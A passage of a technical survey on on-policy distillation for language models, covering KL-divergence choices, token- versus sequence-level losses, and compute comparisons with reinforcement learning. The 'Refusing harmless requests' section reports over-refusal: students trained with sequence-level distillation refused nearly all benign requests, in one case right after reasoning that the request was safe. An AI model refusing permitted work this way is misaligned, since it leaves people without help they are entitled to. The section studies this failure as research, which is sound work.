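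The weak push also affects students that are confidently wrong. If the student gives one token a probability of 0.9999, while the teacher gives it 0.01 and prefers the alternative, reverse KL raises the alternative's logit by only 0.0014, compared with 0.99 for forward KL. Strauss and colleagues prove more generally that, under forward KL, the sizes of all the pushes at a prefix add up to twice the total variation distance, a measure of disagreement that runs from 0 to 1, multiplied by the probability that the student reaches that prefix. The pushes therefore fade only if the models come to agree or the student stops reaching the prefix. Under reverse KL or Jensen–Shannon, they can be arbitrarily small even when the distance is close to 1. Strauss and colleagues connect this to the finding in *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* that reverse KL is poor at making an overconfident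 student less certain.

### From a weak push to a long wait

In the two-token case, a small gradient does make learning slow. Gradient descent directly on the two logits, with a learning rate of 1, raises the token's probability from 0.001 to 0.4 in 8 steps under forward KL and 13 under the equal mixture. Reverse KL takes about 93 steps, and Jensen–Shannon more than 200. From a starting probability of 0.00001, forward KL takes 13 steps and reverse KL about 4,800.

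Strauss and colleagues prove a result of this kind for any vocabulary. Let $p_0$ be the student's initial probability for a token and $|V|$ the number of tokens in the vocabulary. With forward KL or the equal mixture, the number of steps needed to bring the token close to the teacher's probability grows no faster than $\log(1/p_0)$. With reverse KL or Jensen–Shannon it grows at least as fast as

$$\frac{p_0^{-1/(1+\ln(|V|-1))}}{\ln(1/p_0)}.$$

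A power of $1/p_0$ is exponentially larger than its logarithm, so the gap is very large for a rare enough token. But the exponent depends on the size of the vocabulary. For two tokens it is 1, which fits the numbers above. For 150,000 tokens, about the size of Qwen3's vocabulary, it is only 0.08, so making the token a thousand times rarer less than doubles the power term. The power term is a lower bound, so the actual wait may be far longer, but the proof alone is weak evidence of how much a developer would lose with a real model. The proof also applies only to a simplified student, whose logits are free parameters that gradient descent adjusts directly.

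*Adaptive-Policy Distillation* (2026) derives the same vanishing push, but cautions that the result concerns how fast a student learns within a finite budget. The student can still learn the token eventually, and training at other prefixes may help.

Training on sampled tokens gives the same reverse-KL push on average, but the push varies widely between samples. If the student draws the 0.001 token, its score is +6.21 and its logit jumps by about as much. The student draws that token about once in a thousand visits, so a batch that reaches the position 64 times has a 94% chance of never including it. *A Token-Level Analysis of Sampled-Token Reverse-KL On-Policy Distillation* (2026) observed this unevenness in Qwen3 models training on mathematics, where tokens with low student probability accounted for a disproportionate share of the total gradient size. Rare tokens can therefore dominate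 an individual update even though reverse KL promotes them slowly on average.

Forward KL has its own practical problem, because it averages over the teacher's probabilities while the rollouts come from the student. Estimating it from the student's tokens means weighting each one by the ratio of the teacher's probability to the student's, which is 500 for the rare token above. *D²-OPD* (2026), which trains towards targets that can favour tokens the student rarely writes, avoids that estimate because of its high variance and sums over the teacher's most likely tokens instead. It rescales the target's probabilities over this list but not the student's, so the loss falls both when the student moves probability onto the list and when it matches the target's proportions within it. Rescaling the student's probabilities too would remove the first effect, so a rare token would gain only relative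 to the other tokens on the list.

### Functions newer than the student

New knowledge is the obvious case where a student has to write tokens it considers improbable. Strauss and colleagues tested this case with programming interfaces, the named functions and data types through which a program uses a software library. From 14 Python libraries, they collected 96 interfaces first released between October 2024 and April 2025. The student, a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters, came out in September 2024, so its training data couldn't have included the interfaces in released form. Most of the interfaces were wholly new, but eight were new names for existing functions and two had previously existed only as private code.

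For each interface, a language model wrote five short programs that stop just before the interface's name. In one, the code sets up a stream of training examples, with a comment that the stream should repeat a certain number of times. The correct continuation is `.repeat`, which had only just been added to the library. The researchers checked the programs against the libraries and corrected many by hand. After they fine-tuned the teacher, a Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters, on all 480 programs, it named the right interface 94% of the time.

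They then distilled the student for 900 steps under each of the four losses in the table above and examined the 93 programs where it had initially given the first token of the correct name a probability of at most 0.001. The student quickly caught up with the teacher under forward KL and the equal mixture, but was much slower under reverse KL and Jensen–Shannon. These losses compared the full vocabulary at every position, including the first position after the prompt, which the student reached in every rollout. Its probability for the name's first token therefore rose slowly even though the loss included that token whether or not the student sampled it.

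This experiment is better evidence than the theorem of what happens in practice, because the student was a real network trained with AdamW, a standard optimiser that rescales each weight's gradient and could in principle have compensated for small gradients. But the test checked only whether the student wrote the right function name in the same 480 programs it had trained on, whatever arguments followed. The experiment therefore measures how fast a student memorises new names from a teacher, and doesn't show whether it could use the functions in programs of its own.

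### When reverse KL does as well or better

Much on-policy distillation is done on mathematics problems, where the student can usually solve some of the problems already and each problem has several valid solutions. The student rarely has to learn a token to which it assigns almost no probability. Strauss and colleagues trained two small Qwen3 base models on 7,500 competition problems, with larger Qwen3 models as teachers. Before training, the students solved 13.0% and 23.3% of a 500-problem test set. The table shows the percentage they solved after training, averaged over three runs.

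| Student and loss | 4B teacher | 8B teacher | 14B teacher | 32B teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B, forward KL | 49.9 | 49.6 | 48.8 | 47.5 |
| 0.6B, reverse KL | 51.6 | 51.6 | 51.8 | 51.5 |
| 1.7B, forward KL | 66.9 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 64.7 |
| 1.7B, reverse KL | 67.5 | 67.6 | 68.2 | 67.0 |
| Teacher itself | 82.8 | 83.4 | 85.9 | 84.9 |

Reverse KL did at least as well as forward KL with every teacher, and its lead grew with the teacher's size, from 1.7 to 4.0 points for the smaller student and from 0.6 to 2.3 for the larger. The 0.6-point lead is within the variation between runs, but the trend is consistent. Under forward KL, students of the 32-billion-parameter teacher did worse than students of the 4-billion-parameter teacher, even though the larger teacher is better at math.

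The likely reason is the same weighting that slows reverse KL down on rare tokens. Forward KL pushes the student hardest towards tokens that are likely under the teacher but unlikely under the student. Such tokens can begin a line of reasoning that a small model can't complete, and may also carry over incidental features of the teacher's style. Reverse KL mostly raises tokens that the student already writes fairly often and that are reasonably likely under the teacher. To check this, the researchers found the token whose probability rose most during each student's training at each of 1,800 positions. Under reverse KL, that token was typically already likely before training. Under forward KL, it had often been improbable, especially with the larger teacher. This supports the explanation but doesn't prove that the improbable tokens caused the lower scores.

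In the same experiment, the untrained students found a correct answer to 53.4% and 69.8% of the problems at least once in eight attempts. After distillation with reverse KL, they solved nearly as many in a single attempt. Much of the training may therefore have taught the students to produce reliably the solutions they could already produce occasionally, and a loss that favours familiar tokens is well suited to that.

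Earlier training can change which loss works better. *LEAF-OPD* (2026), which uses distillation to make models forget, found that forward KL did better when only the early tokens of a response carried useful supervision, but it suggests that both directions may work well after supervised fine-tuning. Qwen3's recipe includes this step, training students on text from larger models before training them on their own. This makes many of the teacher's tokens less rare for the student, so using reverse KL afterwards should do less harm. When the student lacks the knowledge and has not had this preparation, forward KL or a sum of the two directions is safer.

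### One token, or everything after it

The training described so far treats each prefix separately. This is *token-level* distillation, which GKD and Thinking Machines' method use. *Sequence-level* distillation minimises the reverse KL between the two models' distributions over whole responses, which means adding the scores of all later tokens to each token's own, as with a discount factor of one. The reverse KL between whole responses equals the sum of the next-token reverse KLs, averaged over the prefixes that the student reaches, so the two losses can have exactly the same value even though their gradients differ.

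Discount factors between zero and one give updates between those at the two extremes. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) points out that discounting changes what the student optimises, whereas subtracting the average score at each prefix only reduces noise.

MiniLLM uses the sequence-level loss, and Gu and colleagues found that this loss drove students towards very short responses. This happens because token scores are negative on average, so longer responses tend to have lower totals. A response that stops at once has a total near zero, and some students learned to give empty responses. Others, especially small ones, repeated the same phrase, since a teacher gives high probability to more repetition once a phrase has started repeating.

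Gu and colleagues made three changes to the method:

- Length normalisation divides the sum of later scores by the number of later tokens, so that a long response no longer suffers merely for being long.
- Teacher-mixed sampling draws each training token from a blend of 20% teacher and 80% student, which keeps the rollouts from degenerating. Importance weights roughly correct for the tokens that the student alone would have drawn less often.
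- Single-step decomposition computes each token's immediate score from the whole vocabulary and uses sampling only for the later ones, which reduces variance.

They tested each change by distilling a GPT-2 model with 1.5 billion parameters into one with 125 million and comparing the smaller model's answers with human-written ones. On Rouge-L, a measure of overlapping wording, the full method scored 24.6. It scored 23.7 without single-step decomposition, 20.4 without teacher-mixed sampling, and 14.7 without length normalisation. In the two worst runs, the reverse KL kept falling while the student produced repeated, short or meaningless strings, so the loss alone would not have shown that training was failing.

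With all three corrections, MiniLLM beat the older distillation methods in almost every comparison, for students with 120 million to 7 billion parameters. In the largest comparison, which paired a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA student with a 13-billion-parameter teacher, GPT-4 rated the student's answers at 76.4% of the score it gave the reference answers, against 73.7% for the best older method and 79.0% for the teacher. The student's confidence also matched its accuracy better. In a separate test with GPT-2 models, the errors that build up when a model continues from its own text stopped accumulating after about 150 tokens with MiniLLM but kept growing with the older methods. The older methods trained only on fixed text with forward KL. MiniLLM changed the source of the text, the divergence and the horizon together, so its results don't separate their contributions. GKD doesn't use later scores,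 so it needs none of the three corrections.

### The pull towards tokens on which the models already agree

Earlier objections to later scores concerned noise, as in the variance bounds that Fu and colleagues derived. Strauss and colleagues found a problem that remains even with perfect, noise-free gradients. They call it the future agreement bias. At any prefix $c$, the sequence-level gradient is the same as a token-level reverse-KL gradient towards an altered teacher,

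$$\bar\pi_T(v \mid c) \;\propto\; \pi_T(v \mid c)\; e^{-F(v)},$$

where $F(v)$ is the reverse KL between the two models' distributions over everything that follows $v$. A token loses weight in the altered teacher if the models would disagree after it, however strongly the real teacher recommends it. As the student learns to match the teacher later in the response, $F$ goes to zero and the distortion disappears. Early tokens therefore tend to settle only after late ones have, and sequence-level training runs roughly backwards through the response.

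Strauss and colleagues constructed a navigation task to show how bad this can get. The student starts at the root of a binary tree and chooses A (left) or B (right) at each of $L$ levels. Only the path that goes left every time reaches the goal. The teacher chooses A with probability $1-\delta$, where $\delta$ is tiny, at the root and everywhere in the left half of the tree. In the right half, it chooses A or B with equal probability. The student begins by choosing at random everywhere.

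The two models agree perfectly after a first choice of B but disagree at every remaining level after A. With $L = 15$ and $\delta = 0.0001$, the reverse KL after A is 3.9 per level, or 55 over the 14 remaining levels. The teacher's preference for A at the root is only 9.2 on the same logarithmic scale, so the altered teacher overwhelmingly prefers B.

In the proof, $\delta$ shrinks as $e^{-L}$, where $L$ is the depth of the tree. The disagreement after A then grows as $L^2$, and a single gradient step moves nearly all the student's probability at the root to the wrong branch. The student now hardly ever enters the left half, so the gradients there are tiny and recovery takes a number of steps exponential in $L^2$. Token-level training with any of the three divergences never lowers the probability of A at the root, and it solves the task in roughly $L \ln L$ steps.

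A small transformer trained on the tree with 15 levels made the same mistake under sequence-level training. It put almost all its probability on B and corrected this only after it had matched the teacher at the later levels. It still recovered within a 300-step run, which suggests that the proof overstates the delay for real networks. The proof gives the student separate logits for every prefix, whereas a network shares its weights across prefixes. The experiment also used a less extreme $\delta$ than the proof.

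### Refusing harmless requests

Strauss and colleagues looked for the same pattern in a realistic setting and found it in refusals. A refusal is short and formulaic, so once a response begins with one, two models will agree on nearly all the rest, whereas a helpful answer can continue in many ways.

The researchers took about 6,000 requests, half harmful and half benign, from WildJailbreak, a dataset that includes disguised versions of both kinds. In each prompt, they instructed the model to refuse if it considered the request unsafe. The student was a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters, and the teacher was a Qwen3 model with 8 billion. The teacher refused 17.5% of the benign requests. After sequence-level distillation, the student refused nearly all requests of both kinds and handled fewer correctly than before training. Token-level distillation moved the student's refusal rates closer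 to the teacher's, up for harmful requests and down for benign ones, whichever divergence they used.

Under the formula for the altered teacher, a small disagreement per token can greatly change how often it refuses. Suppose the original teacher makes a single choice between answering, with probability 0.825, and refusing, with probability 0.175. Suppose also that $F$ is 5 after the start of an answer and 0.5 after the start of a refusal (both values of $F$ are invented). Over an answer of 200 tokens, an $F$ of 5 is an average disagreement of only 0.025 per token, but the altered teacher refuses 95% of the time.

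Letting the models reason before they respond delayed the effect but didn't prevent it. The teacher now refused only 7.5% of the benign requests, yet the student still ended up refusing nearly all of them. In one rollout, the student reasoned at some length that a question about getting rid of computer viruses was safe, then refused to answer it. The reasoning can vary a great deal, but the bias acts again where the final response begins.

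The result also held for two of Google's Gemma models, a 4-billion-parameter student and a 27-billion-parameter teacher. The teacher refused 12% of the benign requests, and the researchers chose a prompt under which the untrained student refused more, at 19.5%. Copying the teacher would therefore have lowered the student's refusal rate, so the rise is hard to explain as imitation.

The main gap in this evidence is that the sequence-level runs added up the later scores without MiniLLM's length normalisation. Dividing by length should weaken the advantage of short responses, so Gu and colleagues' full method might over-refuse less. Strauss and colleagues still expect similar trouble wherever a student can choose between an elaborate response and an undesirable stock phrase. For example, a student that is allowed to say it doesn't know the answer could learn to say this much too often.

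### When the bias helps

The same pull toward easy, formulaic responses is useful when those responses are also correct. Strauss and colleagues changed the tree task so that every path beginning with B also counts as a success. This doesn't change training, because neither model is given information about which paths are correct. But sequence-level distillation now succeeds after one step, while the token-level losses need more steps for deeper trees.

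Their practical example is arithmetic with a calculator. Each prompt allowed the model to solve a problem itself or write an expression for a calculator to evaluate, with an instruction that solving it directly was preferable. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 teacher used the calculator in only 7.2% of its responses. But once a response starts with a calculator call, both models can predict the rest, because the expression is already in the problem. Sequence-level training led the 1.7-billion-parameter student to use the calculator for almost every problem, and its accuracy became nearly perfect, higher than the teacher's. Token-level training led it to solve problems directly, as the teacher usually did, but less accurately. The Gemma pair showed a similar contrast, with a teacher that used the calculator 1.4% of the time.

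The bias can therefore help when a task has several solutions and one begins with tokens after which the two models agree and usually reach a correct answer. Strauss and colleagues also cite a separate proof that token-level training can settle on a worse solution than sequence-level training when the student cannot match the teacher. Sequence-level training has no advantage for new knowledge, though, because it raises the probability of rare tokens as slowly as token-level reverse KL does.

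The sequence-level loss still reaches its minimum only when the student matches the teacher, and this teacher rarely uses the calculator. With enough further training, the student should also come to use the calculator rarely, and its accuracy could fall as that happens. A developer who wants to keep the benefit therefore has to stop training early.

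## What it costs compared with reinforcement learning on outcomes

Developers choose on-policy distillation largely because it takes less compute than reinforcement learning on outcomes. The usual explanation is that a score for every token carries more information than a single score for the whole response. Widely repeated figures from Alibaba's Qwen team and Thinking Machines indicate that it needs roughly a tenth of the compute, or less. In both cases, the student learned from a teacher that someone had already paid to train. Tests in 2026 found that the saving depends heavily on the choice of teacher.

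### Counting bits per response

The information argument comes from *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 Thinking Machines post about LoRA, a technique that fine-tunes a model by training a small set of added weights and leaving the original ones unchanged. Reinforcement learning works well even when the added set is tiny, which the post attributes to how little information an outcome reward provides.

In a policy-gradient method, the update from one response is

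$$G = A\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_S(y \mid x),$$

where $A$ is the advantage, a single number computed from the reward. The gradient depends only on the student and the text it wrote, so a developer could compute it without knowing whether the answer was right. Anything the update conveys about the reward function $R$ must therefore come through $A$:

$$I(G; R) \le H(A).$$

Here $I(G;R)$ is the mutual information, the amount by which seeing $G$ reduces uncertainty about $R$, and $H(A)$ is the entropy of the advantage. Both are conditional on the current student and the training history. If the advantage can take $B$ values, its entropy is at most $\log_2 B$ bits, however long the response is. If the reward only marks answers right or wrong, the limit is one bit.

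A pass-or-fail reward gives the most information, one bit per response, when the student solves the problem half the time. At a success rate of 10% it gives 0.47 bits, and at 1% it gives 0.08. A student that never succeeds learns nothing from it. Thinking Machines estimates that a run with 10,000 mathematics problems and 32 responses to each supplies about 320,000 bits in total. Even the smallest LoRA version of an 8-billion-parameter model has about 3 million trainable weights, more than enough to store that information.

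In distillation, the teacher scores every token, so the information available from a response can grow with its length. Thinking Machines gives this as $O(N)$ bits per response, where $N$ is the number of tokens, compared with $O(1)$ for reinforcement learning. For responses of several thousand tokens, the gap could be a factor of thousands.

The argument rests on several assumptions. The one-bit limit applies to policy gradients with a single reward at the end, and Thinking Machines notes that other kinds of reinforcement learning could extract more from each response. The $O(N)$ figure holds only if each additional token adds new information. *Rethinking Supervision Scaling in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) points out that two different prefixes can produce nearly the same update, so counting scored tokens can greatly overestimate the useful signal, as the next section explains. The argument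 also counts bits per response, but a developer pays for computation, including what a large teacher uses to score every token.

The two counts also measure different information. Token scores measure how probable each token is under the teacher, which depends partly on phrasing, and not whether the answer is right. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a blog post that describes itself as speculative, raises a related objection by comparing reinforcement learning with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict every token of ordinary text. Pretraining provides far more bits, but most are irrelevant to the task, while the one bit from an outcome reward is entirely about it. This could explain why reinforcement learning often produces strong gains in as few as ten steps despite providing so few bits.

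For distillation, this objection means the value of a token score depends on how the teacher differs from the student. If they differ mainly in style, the student can receive many bits of information but learn little about solving problems.

### Qwen3's tenfold saving

The *Qwen3 Technical Report* contains the best-known measurement. The Qwen team started with an 8-billion-parameter student that had already trained on text from larger models, then trained it further in two separate runs, one with reinforcement learning and one with on-policy distillation. Both runs used only math and coding prompts.

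| Training of the 8B student | AIME'24 | AIME'25 | MATH500 | LiveCodeBench v5 | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off-policy distillation only | 55.0 | 42.8 | 92.4 | 42.0 | – |
| Followed by reinforcement learning | 67.6 | 55.5 | 94.8 | 52.9 | 17,920 |
| Followed by on-policy distillation | 74.4 | 65.5 | 97.0 | 60.3 | 1,800 |

AIME is an American mathematics competition with 30 questions a year, and the scores here are averages over 64 attempts per question. LiveCodeBench tests programming. Distillation scored higher than reinforcement learning on every benchmark with a tenth of the GPU hours, so it would presumably have needed even fewer to match reinforcement learning's accuracy.

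The Qwen team also measured the share of questions that the student solved at least once in 64 attempts. Distillation raised this share from 90.0% to 93.3% on AIME'24 and from 83.3% to 86.7% on AIME'25, while reinforcement learning left both unchanged. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* takes this as evidence that a teacher can expand the range of solutions a student finds. But each test has only 30 questions, so each gain amounts to one more question solved.

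The 1,800 hours don't include training the teacher. The Qwen team used Qwen3-32B or the 235-billion-parameter flagship as the teacher, and both had been through a longer training process that included reinforcement learning. The flagship's AIME'24 score rose from 70.1 to 85.1 during 170 steps of reinforcement learning. For a company that needs the large model anyway, or an outside developer who can download a suitable teacher, 1,800 hours is a fair estimate of the compute needed to train one more small model. It is a poor estimate for anyone who needs a skill that no available model has.

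The comparison gives only the total hours for each method, without separating the hours spent running the teacher. It also doesn't show whether reinforcement learning had stopped improving the student by the end of its 17,920 hours.

### Where the 9x and 30x come from

Thinking Machines tried to reproduce the distillation half of this result. It first trained the student, Qwen3-8B-Base, on responses that QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, wrote to 400,000 prompts. The student then scored 60% on AIME'24. On-policy distillation raised its score to 70% in about 150 steps, using about 77,000 prompts with four rollouts each.

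For comparison, Thinking Machines estimated by extrapolating the upward trend from the first phase that off-policy training would reach 70% at about 2 million prompts. The compute figures below are in units of 10²⁰ FLOPs (floating-point operations, which are individual additions and multiplications).

| Training | AIME'24 | Teacher's cost | Student's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-policy, 400,000 prompts | 60% | 8.5 | 3.8 |
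| Off-policy, 2 million prompts (extrapolated) | about 70% | 34 | 15 |
| On-policy distillation after the first 400,000 | 70% | 0.84 | 0.82 |

The published savings follow from different choices about what to count:

- If the teacher's text already exists, off-policy training costs only the student's 15 units. On-policy distillation costs 0.84 + 0.82 = 1.66, so the ratio is 15 / 1.66, or 9.
- If the developer must also generate the text, off-policy training costs 34 + 15 = 49 units, and the ratio is 49 / 1.66, or about 30.

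Thinking Machines also gives a figure of 18x for GPU hours, because a teacher can score many tokens in parallel. This matches 15 / 0.82, which counts the teacher's scoring as zero GPU hours.

These ratios leave out the shared first phase. The compute figures in the second row are about four times those in the first, so they appear to cover only the additional 1.6 million prompts. Adding the first phase to both sides reduces the saving to 3.4 times when the text already exists and 4.4 times when it doesn't. A developer who starts from a base model must run both phases, so these smaller ratios are closer to the saving on the whole project.

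The baseline is also hypothetical, since nobody trained this student on 2 million prompts. The true saving would be larger if the student had stopped improving before 70%, but better training text could make the saving smaller. Thinking Machines mentions another 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that reached 86% through off-policy distillation from a DeepSeek model, on an undisclosed number of prompts.

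Thinking Machines reproduced the effectiveness of distillation but did not run reinforcement learning, so neither ratio comes from a direct comparison of the two. It used the Qwen team's figure of 17,920 hours for reinforcement learning and judged, "given some reasonable assumptions", that this took about as much compute as the extrapolated off-policy training.

The table also lists a different teacher from the one that produced the score. Thinking Machines used Qwen3-8B because it worked slightly better than Qwen3-32B, but counted the computation for the larger model. This overstates the computation that distillation needed. An 8-billion-parameter teacher would need about a quarter as much, which would raise the saving from ninefold to nearly fifteenfold. Still, no single run both scored 70% and used the stated amount of computation.

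Thinking Machines ran these experiments on Tinker, the training service it sells, so it has a commercial interest in cheap distillation. It has also published its code and a detailed breakdown of the costs, which make these corrections possible.

### Copying a strategy is cheaper than finding one

In a second experiment, Thinking Machines ran reinforcement learning itself, training Qwen3-8B-Base on mathematics problems for 70 steps. It then used the resulting model as the teacher for a fresh copy of Qwen3-8B-Base. Both runs trained LoRA weights of the same size. The copy matched the teacher's AIME'24 score in fewer than 10 steps, and the reverse KL between the two fell almost to zero.

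That is 7 to 10 times fewer steps, and Thinking Machines estimates that total computation fell by 50 to 100 times, so each distillation step must have used roughly 7 to 10 times less computation. One reason is that the student could train on shorter responses, including unfinished ones that would have earned no outcome reward. Distillation also worked with smaller batches, at least when the student already gave reasonable probability to what the teacher would write. The 50 to 100 times figure is a rough estimate and lacks the kind of FLOP table that supports the 9x and 30x figures.

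Those 70 steps of reinforcement learning produced the teacher in this experiment. That model already existed before distillation began, so distilling it added 1 to 2% to the total compute. The experiment therefore measures only the compute needed to copy a strategy that has already been found. Thinking Machines describes reinforcement learning as a search, in which the model tries variations on its strategies and keeps the ones that earn rewards. Distillation skips the intermediate strategies and teaches only the last one.

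Distillation saves money when several models need the same skill. Suppose a reinforcement-learning run costs 1 unit and a distillation run a fiftieth of that. Training one model by reinforcement learning and distilling it into ten others costs 1.2 units, while ten separate reinforcement-learning runs cost 10. This assumes that all ten students learn as easily as the copy of the original base model did.

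Distillation can also restore a skill that a model has lost. When Thinking Machines fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on a mixture of internal company documents and ordinary chat, its score on questions about the documents rose from 18% to 36%, but its score for following instructions fell from 85% to 79%. Thinking Machines then trained the fine-tuned model on general chat prompts, with the original Qwen3-8B as the teacher. Afterward, the model scored 83% for following instructions and 41% on the document questions. This required no separate teacher, because the developer already had the original model.

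Later work often repeats the savings without these conditions. *SRPO* (2026) says that the larger number of bits "translates directly" into 10 to 100 times fewer training steps. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) attributes the 7 to 10 times fewer steps and the 50 to 100 times less computation to self-distillation, in which the student is its own teacher, usually with extra information. The numbers and the reasons given for them match Thinking Machines' experiment, but that experiment used a teacher trained with reinforcement learning and did not measure how fast a model can learn from itself without one.

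### Learning from a single prompt

Thinking Machines then repeated the experiment with only one training problem, which asked for the limit of $\sqrt{x}\,(\sqrt[3]{x+1} - \sqrt[3]{x-1})$ as $x$ goes to infinity. The student wrote 256 rollouts in each of 20 steps, 5,120 in all, and came close to the teacher's score on AIME'24.

The answer to the problem is 0, so a student rewarded only for the final answer could just learn to write 0. Thinking Machines reports that reinforcement learning on repeated prompts often leads to such memorisation, although it cites one study where training on a single example worked. The teacher also scores the reasoning, which can vary greatly between rollouts on the same problem.

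This run used fewer prompts but more computation than training on varied problems, so the approach could help a developer who has few suitable problems. The result also suggests that much of what the student needed to learn was not specific to any problem. In earlier runs of this kind, Thinking Machines saw models learn through reinforcement learning to backtrack and check their own work, and a student could pick up such habits from almost any mathematics question. A skill that depends on knowing particular facts would probably need more varied prompts.

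### Reinforcement learning at the same compute

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the claim with equal amounts of computation in *Unpacking the Compute Efficiency of Strong-to-Weak OPD against GRPO*. GRPO, or Group Relative Policy Optimization, is a common method for reinforcement learning on outcomes. It samples several responses to each prompt and sets each response's advantage to its reward minus the group's average reward.

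They counted the cost per generated token. If the student has $N_S$ parameters and the teacher $N_T$, the costs in FLOPs are

$$\text{GRPO: } 10N_S, \qquad \text{on-policy distillation: } 10N_S + 2N_T.$$

For a student with $N_S$ parameters, GRPO and distillation both use $2N_S$ floating-point operations to write a token, another $2N_S$ to recompute its log-probability, and $6N_S$ to update the student. Distillation adds $2N_T$ for the forward pass of a teacher with $N_T$ parameters. With a 4-billion-parameter student and an 8-billion-parameter teacher, distillation takes 1.4 times as much compute per token as GRPO. With a 1.7-billion-parameter student and a 32-billion-parameter teacher, it takes nearly 5 times as much, so the student would have to learn nearly 5 times as much from each token for distillation to match GRPO on the same compute.

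When the teacher was an ordinary released Qwen3 model, GRPO generally outperformed distillation. In one comparison, which trained a 4-billion-parameter base model on programming problems, GRPO reached 46.4% on a later set of problems with 0.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs. Distillation from the 8-billion-parameter teacher peaked at 36.7% after 45.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs, and the 32-billion-parameter teacher did worse, at 28.7% after 68.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs. The students' responses also grew longer until they hit the length limit, which increased the compute needed for each step.

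Counting FLOPs overstates the time that large teachers add, because scoring text is faster than generating it. In *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation*, replacing one 4-billion-parameter teacher with three scoring models, of 8, 4 and 4 billion parameters, lengthened each training step by only 20%, from 868 to 1,043 seconds, because most of the time went into generating rollouts. But faster scoring doesn't change the result of the programming test. Even excluding scoring, the run with the 32-billion-parameter teacher used about 26 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs and reached a much lower score than GRPO.

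Liu and colleagues also looked for problems on which distillation should have had the advantage. They sorted mathematics problems by how often the student and a 4-billion-parameter teacher solved them in 32 attempts. In one group, the student never solved the problems and the teacher solved them more than 60% of the time. By the bit count, GRPO should have learned very little from these, yet it outperformed distillation on held-out problems of the same difficulty. A student that fails 32 times may still be able to solve a problem. With a 1% chance of success per attempt, it would fail all 32 attempts 72% of the time, and a long training run gives it many more tries.

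The results were less one-sided on competition problems from outside the training set. Distillation reached a higher peak score than GRPO in three of the eight groups, and the teacher did poorly on all three. The distilled students finished with scores between 15% and 18%, whichever group of problems they had trained on. As in the single-prompt run, part of what they learned seems not to have depended on the prompts.

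These comparisons gave both methods eight rollouts per prompt, which keeps the conditions equal, but only GRPO needs a group of rollouts to compute its advantages. When Liu and colleagues cut distillation to one rollout per prompt, it beat GRPO on mathematics for the same computation, but this lead disappeared on programming and on mixtures of subjects. They also varied the learning rate, batch size, model sizes and training software, including a run on Tinker, and none of these changes reversed the ranking.

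This is hard to reconcile with the Qwen team's tenfold saving. Qwen's student had already trained on text from larger models, which may have prepared it better to learn from its teacher, but GRPO still did better when Liu and colleagues tried students with similar preparation. The difference may instead come from the students' starting points. Qwen's student already scored 55% on AIME'24, while most of Liu and colleagues' students were base models, for which the first gains from reinforcement learning can take very little compute. Distillation may compare better after those gains, but neither study tests this.

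### When the teacher is the student after reinforcement learning

The result was very different when Liu and colleagues used a teacher trained with GRPO from the student's own base model. With one rollout per prompt, a 4-billion-parameter student matched this teacher on mathematics using 50 times fewer FLOPs than GRPO had needed to reach the same accuracy. With eight rollouts per prompt, it needed 6 times fewer. Efficiency was similarly high with a larger student, on programming, and in a second family of models.

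This supports the low end of Thinking Machines' estimate of 50 to 100 times and shows how much the ratio depends on the number of rollouts. It also counts against the simple version of the information argument. A released Qwen3 model and a GRPO-trained copy of the student both score every token, so they should provide similar numbers of bits, but they differ in how many of those bits are useful. The GRPO-trained copy differs from the student only through changes that helped to earn rewards, while a separately developed model differs in many other ways. Larger base models trained with GRPO also made good teachers at first, but the student matched its teacher's full accuracy only when the two were the same size.

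For a single subject, as in Thinking Machines' experiment, copying such a teacher only adds to the total compute. Distillation makes more sense when a model has to be good at several subjects. Liu and colleagues trained separate specialists with GRPO and then distilled them into one student, using the matching specialist as the teacher for each prompt. Distillation added 5.2% to the compute for training two specialists, in mathematics and programming, and 8.0% to the compute for training four. The two-subject version reached the accuracy of GRPO on the combined subjects with 42% fewer FLOPs, and GRPO on the combination never matched the final merged student within the tested budget. The 42% saving is much smaller than the 50-fold one, but it covers the whole process, including the search. Recent large models, including DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K3, combine specialists in this way.

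*Guide, Then Let Go* (2026), which trains agents that act over many steps, also counts the teacher's training. It compares GRPO alone with GRPO plus distillation at equal GPU hours. The figures are success rates during training.

| Task | GRPO | GRPO plus distillation | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 71.9% | 73.6% | 74.4% |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 64.0% | 58.8% | 58.6% |
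| ScienceWorld (science experiments) | 27.8% | 39.7% | 32.5% |

Adding distillation to GRPO helped a lot on the science tasks, where GRPO alone was still behind the teacher. On the shopping tasks, GRPO alone had overtaken the teacher, and adding distillation lowered the final result to almost exactly the teacher's level. A later section covers ways to keep the early benefit and still exceed the teacher.

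### Paying for the student's own rollouts

Off-policy distillation is another alternative to on-policy distillation, and it can reuse the same teacher-written text for many students. On-policy distillation has to generate new rollouts throughout training, so the extra compute is worthwhile only if it produces a better student.

*On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, a study from September 2026, tested this by varying the source of the training text while keeping the rest of the training the same. In the main experiments, 1-billion-parameter Llama students learned from 8-billion-parameter teachers on medical questions, science questions and Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. Averaged over the three tasks, the best on-policy setting scored 72% and the best off-policy setting 73%.

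The choice of divergence mattered more. With forward KL, students scored between 71% and 73% at both learning rates, regardless of who wrote the text, while scores with reverse KL ranged from 35% to 72%. On Countdown, reverse KL at the lower learning rate worked much better when the student trained on its own text. Much of the apparent need for on-policy text may therefore come from the usual choice of reverse KL, and developers who use forward KL could often skip the extra rollouts.

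On-policy training did have an advantage on harder problems. When students trained on Countdown puzzles with three numbers were tested on puzzles with four, those trained on their own text scored 10 to 15% higher, with either divergence. But this lead didn't always last through further training. After 300 steps of reinforcement learning on four-number puzzles, the best results came from students trained off-policy, even though some of them had scored near zero before those steps.

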